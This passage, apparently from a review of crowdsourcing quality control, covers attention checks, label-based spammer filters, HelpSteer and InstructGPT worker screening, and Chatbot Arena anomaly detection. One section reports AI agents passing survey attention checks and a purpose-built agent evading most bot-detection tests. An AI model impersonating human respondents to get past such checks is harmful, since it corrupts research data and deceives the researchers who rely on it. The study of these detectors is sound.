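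Equal failure rates don't prevent this. Suppose, in an example adapted from their proof, that a project tests whether long instructions make workers call a reply harmful more often than short ones do. The instructions change nobody's answer. A third of the workers would always say "harmful", and they pass the check only after the long instructions. Another third would always say "not harmful", and they pass only after the short ones. The rest would also always say "not harmful", but they pass after either set of instructions. A third of each group therefore fails. Among those who pass, half of the long-instruction group says "harmful", compared with nobody in the short-instruction group.

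Aronow and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they repeated a survey experiment about a military strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons lab. Participants read that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and a conventional one had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, and then answered a question about the difference. Almost the same share failed this question in the 90% and 45% versions (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% version and 63.7% in the 45% version.

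Excluding the people who failed the check also made support for a nuclear strike seem to rise steadily as conventional weapons became less effective. With everyone included, support was practically the same in the 70% and 45% versions. Some of the people who failed had treated a drop from 90% to 70% as a large difference, when the expected answer was moderate. They had apparently read the text and judged it differently, so the check was partly measuring opinion.

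This bias arises only when someone compares groups, so it doesn't affect a project that is just collecting labels. It matters for research on effort-consistency checks. If a text box tires or annoys workers, they may fail a later attention check as a result, and removing them would bias the comparison with workers who had no text box.

Placing the check before the treatment avoids the problem, though the results then describe only people who pay attention. Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several checks and showing the results at each level of attention. Aronow and colleagues accept this as long as the checks come first. In the survey of medical students, the researchers spaced three checks through the questionnaire, kept most people who failed two or more in the main analysis, and then examined them separately. An annotation project could likewise publish its label distribution with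 and without the workers who failed.

### Automated respondents

Attention checks rely on the assumption that a person is reading the question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to complete surveys and gave it 20 attention checks, 300 times each. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and was perfect on 18 of the 20 checks. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now well out of date. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) concludes that AI agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

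An agent like this would probably also pass repeated items and most factual known-answer questions. Passing shows that a person or an AI read the question, but an AI's answers are no use to a project collecting human preferences.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete one survey, which is much easier than surviving on a platform that checks identities and tracks accounts over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction is fair. Two 2026 studies tried to measure how many agents are actually taking surveys, which is a separate question.

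Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and almost no humans, and the attention check was not one of them. The researchers then counted how many respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of those five:

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
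|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate does not differ reliably from the rate among people tested in person. The tests caught every ordinary commercial agent that ran without human help. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, evaded four of the five, and the designer didn't try to evade the fifth. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

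These rates don't exactly measure the share of AI agents, because a person who pastes in text can also fail. In the same survey, Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than in-person respondents did, with an average of 2.33 against 0.86. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI responses can distort findings. But people who use AI in surveys presumably approve of it, so the filter may also have removed some real human opinions.

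*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found far fewer agents. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like output from old-fashioned scripts than from modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents.

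Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded that study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood declined to take part in the study and objects that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific hasn't released the detector. Zhang and colleagues' much higher figures come from tests that other researchers can inspect, but those tests also flag some human behaviour, so the true share of agents on most platforms may lie between the two estimates.

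Both studies found the worst data on Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for many of the experiments in earlier sections. Most of those experiments predate agents of this kind, so the finding doesn't undermine them, but repeating them there today might draw very different workers. Few new projects will be able to use Mechanical Turk, because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

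## Tests on datasets where the spammers are known

Projects can use response times and written answers to catch spammers, rather than relying only on agreement between workers. If a project keeps the labels of the people it catches this way, researchers can run a label-based filter on the full data and check whom it removes. Fleisig and colleagues did this with MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth's worker quality score, and compared all three with removing people at random.

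Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but could use only two. Most of the others had no record of who the spammers were, and some had only one person removed. The spammers' answers no longer existed for several, including Gadiraju and colleagues' survey and the 2013 tests by Soberón and colleagues.

The first usable dataset was DICES-350, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In it, 123 American workers, 19 of them known spammers, judged the safety of 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Workers answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the worker's overall rating of that conversation "unsafe". The filter tests used these overall ratings.

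The second dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed 207 Mechanical Turk workers about pay, privacy and rejected work. The test used 16 questions answered on a seven-point scale and counted 40 of the workers as spammers.

### What the filters did to the data

Each method ranked the workers by score, and Fleisig and colleagues removed increasing numbers of them from the bottom. The first row shows the accuracy of removing nobody, which follows from the counts of spammers.

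| Measure | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of removing nobody | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy of filtering | MACE and kappa do better while they remove under 10% of workers; CrowdTruth soon does worse | No method does better at any cut-off |
| Entropy (variety of answers to each item) | Generally falls, fastest with CrowdTruth | Generally falls, fastest with CrowdTruth |
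| Standard deviation of all labels | Falls with CrowdTruth, but not with MACE or kappa | Falls with all three, most with CrowdTruth |
| Error in the average label | Eventually rises, much faster with CrowdTruth | Changes little until 5% of workers are gone, then rises |

A filter is more accurate than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES-350, removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% (three to five people) gave the best results. After 12 removals, MACE and kappa were no more accurate than removing nobody, so only about half of those 12 can have been spammers. On the survey, spammers were never a majority of the people removed.

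Low accuracy doesn't by itself make a filter useless, so Fleisig and colleagues also measured what happened to the label distribution.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers to an item are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the share of workers who gave each one. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1, a 70–30 split 0.88, a 90–10 split 0.47 and a unanimous answer 0. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the entropy of every item and took the average. Random removal barely changed this average, while CrowdTruth lowered it quickly.

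A drop in entropy can be a good sign. Random spammers spread answers out, so removing them should lower entropy, while removing people who all give the same popular answer should raise it. To find out whether the filtered data had moved closer to honest opinion, Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label with the average among workers who weren't known spammers. All the methods eventually made this error larger. (Part of the increase is unavoidable, because an average over fewer people is noisier.)

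The DICES figures show how filtering can do more damage than the spam. Among the 104 workers who weren't spammers, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". If all 19 spammers had always answered "safe", keeping them would have lowered the share of "unsafe" ratings from 33% to 28%. A filter that removed nine of those spammers and ten honest workers who rate 70% of conversations "unsafe" would have lowered it to 26%.

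Fleisig and colleagues conclude that projects should remove fewer than 5% of workers based on their labels, which is at most six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey. Even if everyone removed were a spammer, 13 of the 19 spammers would remain in the first dataset and 30 of the 40 in the second. The advice limits the damage filtering can do, but a project with this much spam needs another way to find most of it.

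CrowdTruth may have performed poorly partly because it allows for ambiguous items, which makes a worker's score depend mostly on the clear ones. Somebody who always clicks the most common answer does well on clear items.

### Simulated spammers and real ones

Fleisig and colleagues also tested the filters on simulated spammers. When the spammers picked answers at random, all three filters were clearly more accurate than removing nobody, on both datasets. Accuracy was highest when the number of people removed equalled the number of simulated spammers, as it should be.

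Fixed spammers, who always gave the dataset's most common answer, were much harder to catch. On DICES-350, MACE identified them perfectly, but filtering with kappa or CrowdTruth never did better than removing nobody. On the survey, all three methods failed. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, and MACE treated that answer as correct, so it rated the fixed spammers as flawless and honest people with varied opinions as incompetent by comparison.

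The simulation may have been unfair to kappa. All the simulated spammers gave the same answer, which makes kappa 0/0 for any pair of them. Depending on how the software handles 0/0, it may have counted them as agreeing perfectly.

The real spammers were mostly hard to tell from honest workers. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the entropy of each person's answers, which is low when the answers rarely vary, and plotted it against the filters' scores. Most spammers fell within the honest workers' range. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had very low entropy. MACE caught many of them and CrowdTruth caught some. The spammers a filter could identify were less random than honest workers, although many filters are designed to catch people who are more random. This casts doubt on tests that simulate only random spammers, such as Raykar and Yu's.

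In DICES-350, one "yes" in 16 questions makes a conversation "unsafe", so somebody who chose at random between "yes", "no" and "unsure" on every question would get an overall rating of "unsafe" 99.8% of the time. The filters used the overall ratings, where this random spammer would look like a fixed spammer. Somebody who clicked "no" throughout would get a rating of "safe" every time. Fleisig and colleagues don't say which answer the low-entropy spammers gave. A mixture of random clickers and people who always clicked "no" would explain why CrowdTruth caught only some of them, since constant "unsafe" ratings disagree with the majority much more often than constant "safe" ratings. Counting each worker's answers to the 16 separate questions would show whether there was such a mixture.

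### The worker who always says "no" or "none"

A spammer whose rating is always "safe" agrees with an honest worker about 60% of the time. Two honest workers would agree just under half the time if they gave their usual mix of answers without regard to the conversation. Honest workers therefore have to judge conversations a good deal alike to agree with each other as often as the spammer agrees with them. The same applies to someone who always picks "none" where that answer is common.

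*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each post's view on Brexit. Most posts were "neither" for nor against. Agreement was lower than expected, so the researchers checked the data and found several prolific workers who weren't reading the posts. They removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time and collected new labels for the affected posts. Because most posts were "neither", a worker who gave that answer every time could easily pass this filter.

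If the choice was between "pro", "anti" and "neither", a worker who picks each at random equally often would agree with the majority 33% of the time, which is above the cut-off. A worker who always clicks "neither" would agree far more often, because most of the data is "neither". The rule therefore mainly catches workers who keep choosing a rare answer. The researchers describe the bad workers' labels as random or contrary to the expected pattern, but those are also the only kinds of spam that would look odd in such data.

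Honest and careless use of a no-category option can also look alike. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a worker who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The worker may have been careless or may have had a strict idea of what counts as emotional. Filtering the data raised agreement even between the other two workers, from 0.38 to 0.49 on a scale with a maximum of 1, which suggests that the remaining items were easier. The study therefore warns that the effects of the worker's sparse labelling are hard to separate from those of item selection.

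Fleisig and colleagues didn't test effort-consistency checks, but their results suggest that these checks could make a filter work better. A spammer who always clicks "none" is very hard to detect if "none" is the usual answer. If a text box leads him to click "treats" instead, he will disagree with most people and be easier to catch. But removing him wouldn't restore any honest "none" answers that the box had also discouraged.

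### How reliable the lists of spammers are

All these results depend on the lists of known spammers, and the DICES list isn't independent of the labels. Aroyo and colleagues assessed the workers by hand after the job, looking for people who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast. To check speed, they calculated how often each worker took less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time per conversation, which was two minutes.

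Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe the procedure for a larger collection that includes the same 350 conversations. They flagged workers who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated the same response, or took an unusually short or long time. They then inspected every flagged worker's answers before deciding whom to remove.

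So part of Fleisig and colleagues' test measures how well one filter agrees with another. Giving fixed answers was one way to get on the list of spammers, so it isn't surprising that the most recognisable spammers gave them. Flagging people for disagreement also favours the three filters, because they look for disagreement too. If the manual review removed some honest dissenters, their opinions are missing from the "true" distribution, and a filter scores better for removing them.

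The survey's list of spammers is more independent of the filters because two of its authors compiled it from the compulsory written answers, without using the ratings that the filters later processed. They looked for text that several respondents had submitted word for word, text copied from the question, numbers where none made sense, and incoherent replies. Huang and colleagues say that these answers made it easiest to spot people who might have gone unnoticed in a rating task. This supports asking for text, at least when somebody reads it, although they warn that better text generators may weaken the method.

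This more independent list is also the one on which every filter failed, but the survey gave the filters very little data. MACE estimates seven numbers for each worker from 16 answers, and it treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so choosing 6 when others choose 7 counts as much of a disagreement as choosing 1. With hundreds of answers per person, the filters might have done better.

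The survey's list of spammers may also be incomplete. Huang and colleagues dropped 59 people for spam or unfinished answers, but only 40 count as spammers in the later test. The other 19 were presumably dropped for unfinished answers, which would put them among the honest workers in that test. Some careless respondents may also have got through. Huang and colleagues call it surprising that about 70% of the respondents they analysed said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, since earlier research had put median earnings there at $1.77 an hour.

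Neither dataset contains preference comparisons. Two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, do contain them and were among the 22 that Fleisig and colleagues considered, but neither has a list of known spammers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of each worker in both. In MultiPref, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4. If random guessing would score 0.5, a worker with many comparisons who scores well below that is more likely to have different taste than to be guessing, but nobody can check this without knowing who the spammers are.

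### A newer dataset that keeps its rejected workers

DIVE, a dataset on the safety of AI-generated images, could provide a third test. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 demographic groups on Prolific and had each person rate about 50 images and the prompts that produced them. They excluded low-quality workers from their main results, which cover 637 people, but kept them in the published data. The recruitment figures imply that they excluded between 53 and 113 people.

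Each worker also saw five harmless images as attention checks, such as an Irish dog generated from a prompt asking for one. The expected answer was "not at all harmful", so a fixed spammer who always gave that answer would pass every check. To catch these spammers, Rastogi and colleagues also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Other flags included finishing in under 20 minutes and writing fewer than two comments.

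The limit of 35 could easily flag honest people. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images, and their majority verdict was "unsafe" for only 24%. A worker who agreed with those verdicts would find about 38 of 50 images safe and, if "safe" meant "not at all harmful", would be flagged. But a flag only led to a manual review, where substantive comments could clear the worker. This is a sensible use of written answers, because someone who finds few images harmful can explain labels that look like spam.

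DIVE shares some of DICES's weaknesses as a test. Its list of rejected workers also depends partly on label patterns, because its reviewers treated formulaic answers as a sign of low effort. Each person rated only about 50 of the 1,000 images, so a filter has less evidence per worker than it does in DICES-350.

### Whether some groups lose more workers

Attention checks can exclude some groups more often than others, and so can reviews of finished work. Aroyo and colleagues published the demographic make-up of all 123 workers and of the 104 they kept. Subtracting one from the other shows whom they removed:

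| Group | Removed | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Women | 5 of 62 | 8% |
| Asian | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| Black | 6 of 29 | 21% |
| Latine | 0 of 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| White | 5 of 30 | 17% |
| Generation Z | 7 of 56 | 13% |
| Millennial | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 4 of 31 | 13% |

If men and women were equally likely to be removed, a gap as unusual as this one would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With three characteristics to compare, that is only weak evidence of a real difference. The absence of removed Latine workers could also be luck. Unusual disagreement was one reason for a review, and Latine workers agreed with each other more than any other group did, which may partly explain why none were removed. But the agreement figures come from the workers who were kept, and a group with no careless members would agree more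 anyway.

Losing more men than women probably changed the results very little. In one conversation, a user leaves to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot promises to be there when they return. Homan and colleagues report that 61% of women and 55% of men called this unsafe. Men's share of the workers fell from 50% to 45%, which would move the overall figure by about a quarter of a percentage point.

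Race made a much bigger difference, with 70% of Black workers and 36% of White workers calling the conversation unsafe. But removing 12 typical Black workers would lower the overall share only from 59% to 57%, while removing 12 workers *because* they said "unsafe" would lower it to 53%. A filter can therefore distort opinion considerably without changing the demographic balance, so checking the balance won't reveal the distortion.

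These removals came from a manual review. Fleisig and colleagues don't report the gender, race or age of the workers that MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa removed, but anyone could count them from the DICES data, which include all three. The same count would be worth doing for DIVE, where Black workers gave the images an average harm rating of 1.20 and White workers 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 4. A rule against too many "not harmful" answers will therefore probably flag more White workers.

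*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, provides less direct evidence on filtering and demographics. It reports that some automatic quality filters excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates, but those filters select the material that goes into a dataset, not the workers who label it.

A project could also score workers by their agreement with a language model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models, all now well out of date, with human labels on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with some groups than with others, but those groups differed between datasets. Agreement depended far more on how much people disagreed about the item. Scoring workers this way might not consistently penalise one group, but it would still penalise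 workers who happened to get the most disputed items.

Checking any of this requires truthful demographic data, which may be hard to get. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of respondents said questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and about 42% said the same about gender.

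## How human-feedback projects filter their workers

Companies that train chatbots seldom publish the labels of workers they rejected, so outsiders can't test their filters as Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE and CrowdTruth. Some companies do describe their procedures. Many companies hire workers through brokers such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that specialists can earn $150 an hour or more through these brokers.

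Small academic studies can be at the other extreme. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison and took the majority vote of three. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker would have to judge a pair about every five seconds. That pace leaves little time to apply the instructions, which asked for a choice that balanced helpfulness and length according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). The study required workers to have a 95% approval rate, which measures how often earlier customers accepted their work on other jobs, most of which presumably paid better.

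### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI screened its workers before they started on InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts out of seven, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with their own labels and a grade of six.

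A 75% cut-off is quite demanding. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT rankings were about as hard, a candidate who agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another would probably have missed the cut-off.

OpenAI also hired an unscreened group from the same sources. These workers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the difference doesn't mean that screening lowered agreement, but there is no sign that screening raised it.

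Ouyang and colleagues used the second group to check whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. Both groups preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the older model, at about the same rate. That is reassuring, but GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, and people with very different tastes can agree that this is bad. In a closer test, the researchers divided the screened workers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of workers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The drop is small, but everyone in the test had passed the same screening.

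After hiring, OpenAI sent most comparisons to just one worker each to save money. No label-based filter could compare those choices with anyone else's, so OpenAI depended heavily on hiring careful people. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, projects typically screen workers by their agreement with each other and with experts.

### Keeping the answers that match

The chip maker NVIDIA has published more detail about its HelpSteer datasets, which it uses to train reward models. For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American workers rated AI answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI, which supplied the workers, put every rating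 through at least two human reviews and removed workers who it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The project discarded about half of all the ratings.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used preference comparisons from the same collection and again kept the three closest judgments for each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with more than 6,400 workers in 77 countries and regions. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

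| Data | Agreement at first | Later agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706, after clearer guidelines, reviews, removing workers and keeping the closest three | 0.791, after dropping items with wide gaps |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843, after keeping the closest three and dropping wide gaps | 0.878, after also dropping near-ties |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | – | 0.890 |

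These increases are less impressive than they look, because keeping only the ratings that agree automatically raises agreement. Suppose five people rate every answer by guessing a score from 0 to 4, with each score equally likely. Their weighted kappa is zero. If the project keeps the three closest ratings for each answer, kappa rises to about 0.82, which is higher than HelpSteer2's final figure.

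Dropping items with gaps of more than two points wouldn't catch the guessers either, because three of any five ratings always survive. If the middle rating is 2 or more, the top three all lie between 2 and 4. If it is less than 2, the bottom three are all 0 or 1.

HelpSteer2's ratings are clearly much better than guesswork. Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, so only about a fifth of them can have needed two raters beyond the first three. A reward model trained on the data scored 88.8% on the RewardBench test, while one trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1%. But NVIDIA had also changed the prompts, the AI answers and the number of workers per answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering.

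The best argument for discarding outliers comes from a related dataset of written feedback. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) read some of the early annotations and found that people whose rating differed from the others' tended to be mistaken. In their example, one person calls an answer slightly helpful when four others call it perfectly helpful. They don't report how often the outlier was right. A fairly inexpensive way to measure how much this filter helps would be to train one reward model on the closest three ratings and another on three random ones.

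### What the written reasons were for

In both preference datasets, workers either picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or chose "Neither response is valid". They had to write a reason whatever they chose, so "Neither response is valid" was not an obvious shortcut, unlike NONE in the CrowdTruth team's medical task.

Workers could choose "neither" when both answers were bad. For example, asked for the time in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, one AI answered 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is early the next morning. NVIDIA discarded these votes, and in HelpSteer3-Preference a single "neither" removed the whole comparison. If each worker independently chose "neither" on 5% of items, this rule would delete 14% of comparisons with three workers and 23% of those with five. The rule is defensible if the aim is to teach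 a model which of two answers is better, but researchers can't use the filtered data to measure how often workers thought both were bad.

NVIDIA's process also removed ties. The form had no button for them because NVIDIA wanted people to look harder for differences. When people's slight preferences pointed in opposite directions, the average usually rounded to zero, and 22% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons were therefore left out of reward-model training. NVIDIA also excluded the roughly 7.6% of written reasons that stated no overall preference, including some that called the two answers equal, an opinion people couldn't express with the buttons.

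Wang and colleagues tested the HelpSteer2 reasons as training material. A reward model that learned to write a reason before giving its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that learned only the verdict scored 90.0%. These scores don't measure whether writing a reason improved the worker's choice. Every worker had to write one, so there was no group to compare them with.

The workers' written reasons give some indication of what they paid attention to. A language model classified 61% of the reasons as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as discussing style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their guidelines, which told workers to put substance first. But a worker who preferred an answer because it was friendlier might still have written down a factual point.

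HelpSteer3-Preference shortened the reasons to between 10 and 50 words and prescribed how they should begin. "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2" is already eight words, so two more would meet the minimum, which seems unlikely to deter anyone. Workers on the feedback dataset had to write 50 to 250 words on each answer, and a separate group then edited the answers to follow that feedback. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and made their own changes. Those edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, while later edits that followed the feedback lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it.

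Workers also differed in how strongly they expressed their preferences, and the reason is unclear. Scale AI's workers on general, science and coding questions mostly said that one answer was "better". On the multilingual questions, where a company called Translated supplied the workers, preferences clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation fits all the data alone, though a combination might. HelpSteer2-Preference also used Scale AI's workers, but its preferences clustered around zero, and the coding prompts produced strong preferences even though they came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

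### Whose taste survives

Screening candidates by how often they agree with the researchers can remove most people with a minority preference before the work starts. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 70 share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 85% of comparisons, while 30 like longer answers and agree on 60%. If the test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 15, about 65 of the first group and about four of the second will pass, so people who like longer answers fall from 30% of the candidates to under 6% of the team.

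Majority voting then removes most of the remaining disagreement. On comparisons where the two groups disagree completely, a majority of five randomly chosen candidates would favour the longer answer 16% of the time. A majority of five people from the screened team would do so on fewer than one comparison in 600. Every worker in this example was honest, yet a reward model trained on the screened team's majority labels would have almost no evidence that anybody likes longer answers.

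The case for doing this anyway is that many projects want workers to apply set criteria rather than report their own preferences. HelpSteer2 told workers to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Someone who always prefers long answers is failing to do that job, not contributing a valuable minority view. OpenAI told its InstructGPT workers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A good worker should therefore sometimes have judged the same comparison differently in the two stages, whatever their own taste.

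This argument holds only for pairs that the written guidelines settle. The same guidelines describe some slight preferences as a matter of personal taste, and a project that screens candidates on such pairs rejects people for their taste. It would be safer to screen on pairs where the guidelines give a clear answer, such as those where only one answer is correct. Ouyang and colleagues openly say that OpenAI's method produces a model that follows the preferences of its workers and researchers rather than "human values" in general. They also suggest giving members of a minority more weight when a text particularly affects that group, which is possible only if some of them passed the screening.

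### Voters nobody hired

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, does not screen its voters. Visitors type any question they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). They can choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Every option takes one click and nobody gets paid, so voters have little reason to rush or to be careful.

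By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. That is fewer than three votes each, which is too little to judge most of them by. For heavier users, Chiang and colleagues devised a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models:

p = (1 + earlier votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + all earlier votes)

M = −2 × Σ ln(p)

The second model is the one later in the platform's list, regardless of where it appears on the screen. A small p means the vote was surprising, and M adds up the surprises. The test checks M at five random moments during a person's first 100 votes and flags the person if M is above a threshold, which rises with the number of votes.

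If someone keeps choosing a second model that normally wins 20% of the time, each vote adds 3.2 to M, which reaches 161 after 50 votes. The test flags this person because the threshold at that point is 131, on the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues tried. But if the models are evenly matched, a vote for the second adds only 1.4 and a vote for the first adds nothing. For someone clicking at random, M would be about 35 after 50 votes, and no pattern of clicks could push it above 69. The formula therefore cannot detect random clicking on close matches, which the site shows most often.

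Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 people. They had read the people's prompts and classed 25 of them as anomalous, for instance because someone had typed "hi" 100 times. The other 25 looked normal. The test flagged 13 of the anomalous users, or 52%, and one normal user. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but that is roughly the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14).

Half of the people in this trial were anomalous, presumably a far larger share than on the real site. If only 5% of voters were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, the test would catch 26 anomalous users among 1,000 voters and wrongly flag 38 normal ones.

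The votes still seem decent overall. Graduate students who spent three to five minutes checking each comparison agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters overlooking factual errors.

A small share of votes can change chatbot rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that models can move by up to five places if 10% of votes come from people who don't care or who want to promote a particular model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that deleting two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first.

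Both of those votes recorded a loss by one version of GPT-4 to a much weaker model. The Bradley–Terry formula adjusts scores by the gap between the actual and expected result, so if a model should win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss in an even match would. Someone who votes at random produces many such upsets. However, these two votes were the most influential that the researchers could find among tens of thousands, and the models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. The deleted votes may also have been honest. One came from a student asking for C++ projects to put on a CV, who could well have preferred the weaker model's ideas.

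### Reasons written by a chatbot

Paid workers can now ask a chatbot to do the writing. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a small job summarising medical abstracts had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30% when workers got no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it less convenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the estimate by about half. However, the summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained less of the essential information.

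Later measurements cover different things, so they don't form a trend. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions. The 2026 tests for automated respondents flagged far more people on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, but they can't separate AI agents from people who paste in text.

A written reason used to be decent evidence of effort because faking a good one took almost as long as answering honestly. Suppose 80% of workers are honest, and 95% of honest workers write a specific, sensible reason. If only 10% of spammers do so, a sensible reason raises the chance that its writer is honest from 80% to 97%. If a chatbot lets 95% of spammers write one, the chance stays at 80%.

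The written reason doesn't have to match a real judgment, because a worker can click on either answer, paste both into a chatbot and ask why the chosen one is better. An honest worker who obeys a ban on AI still has to write up to 250 words of feedback by hand. The text box therefore makes more work for honest workers than for the spammers it was supposed to discourage.

Formatting rules may make chatbot-written reasons harder to spot. HelpSteer3-Preference bans AI tools but asks annotators to write their reasons in complete sentences, with no grammatical errors, no first person and a fixed opening. These requests are reasonable for a project with 40,000 comparisons to process, but honest reasons written this way will look rather like a chatbot's.

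If workers also let the chatbot choose the answer, agreement filters can make the damage worse. Workers using the same chatbot will often get the same verdict, while human guessers disagree with each other. If three of five workers use the chatbot this way, a filter that keeps the three closest answers keeps the chatbot's verdict and discards the two human answers. The errors are also systematic. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

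### Dismissals and sabotage

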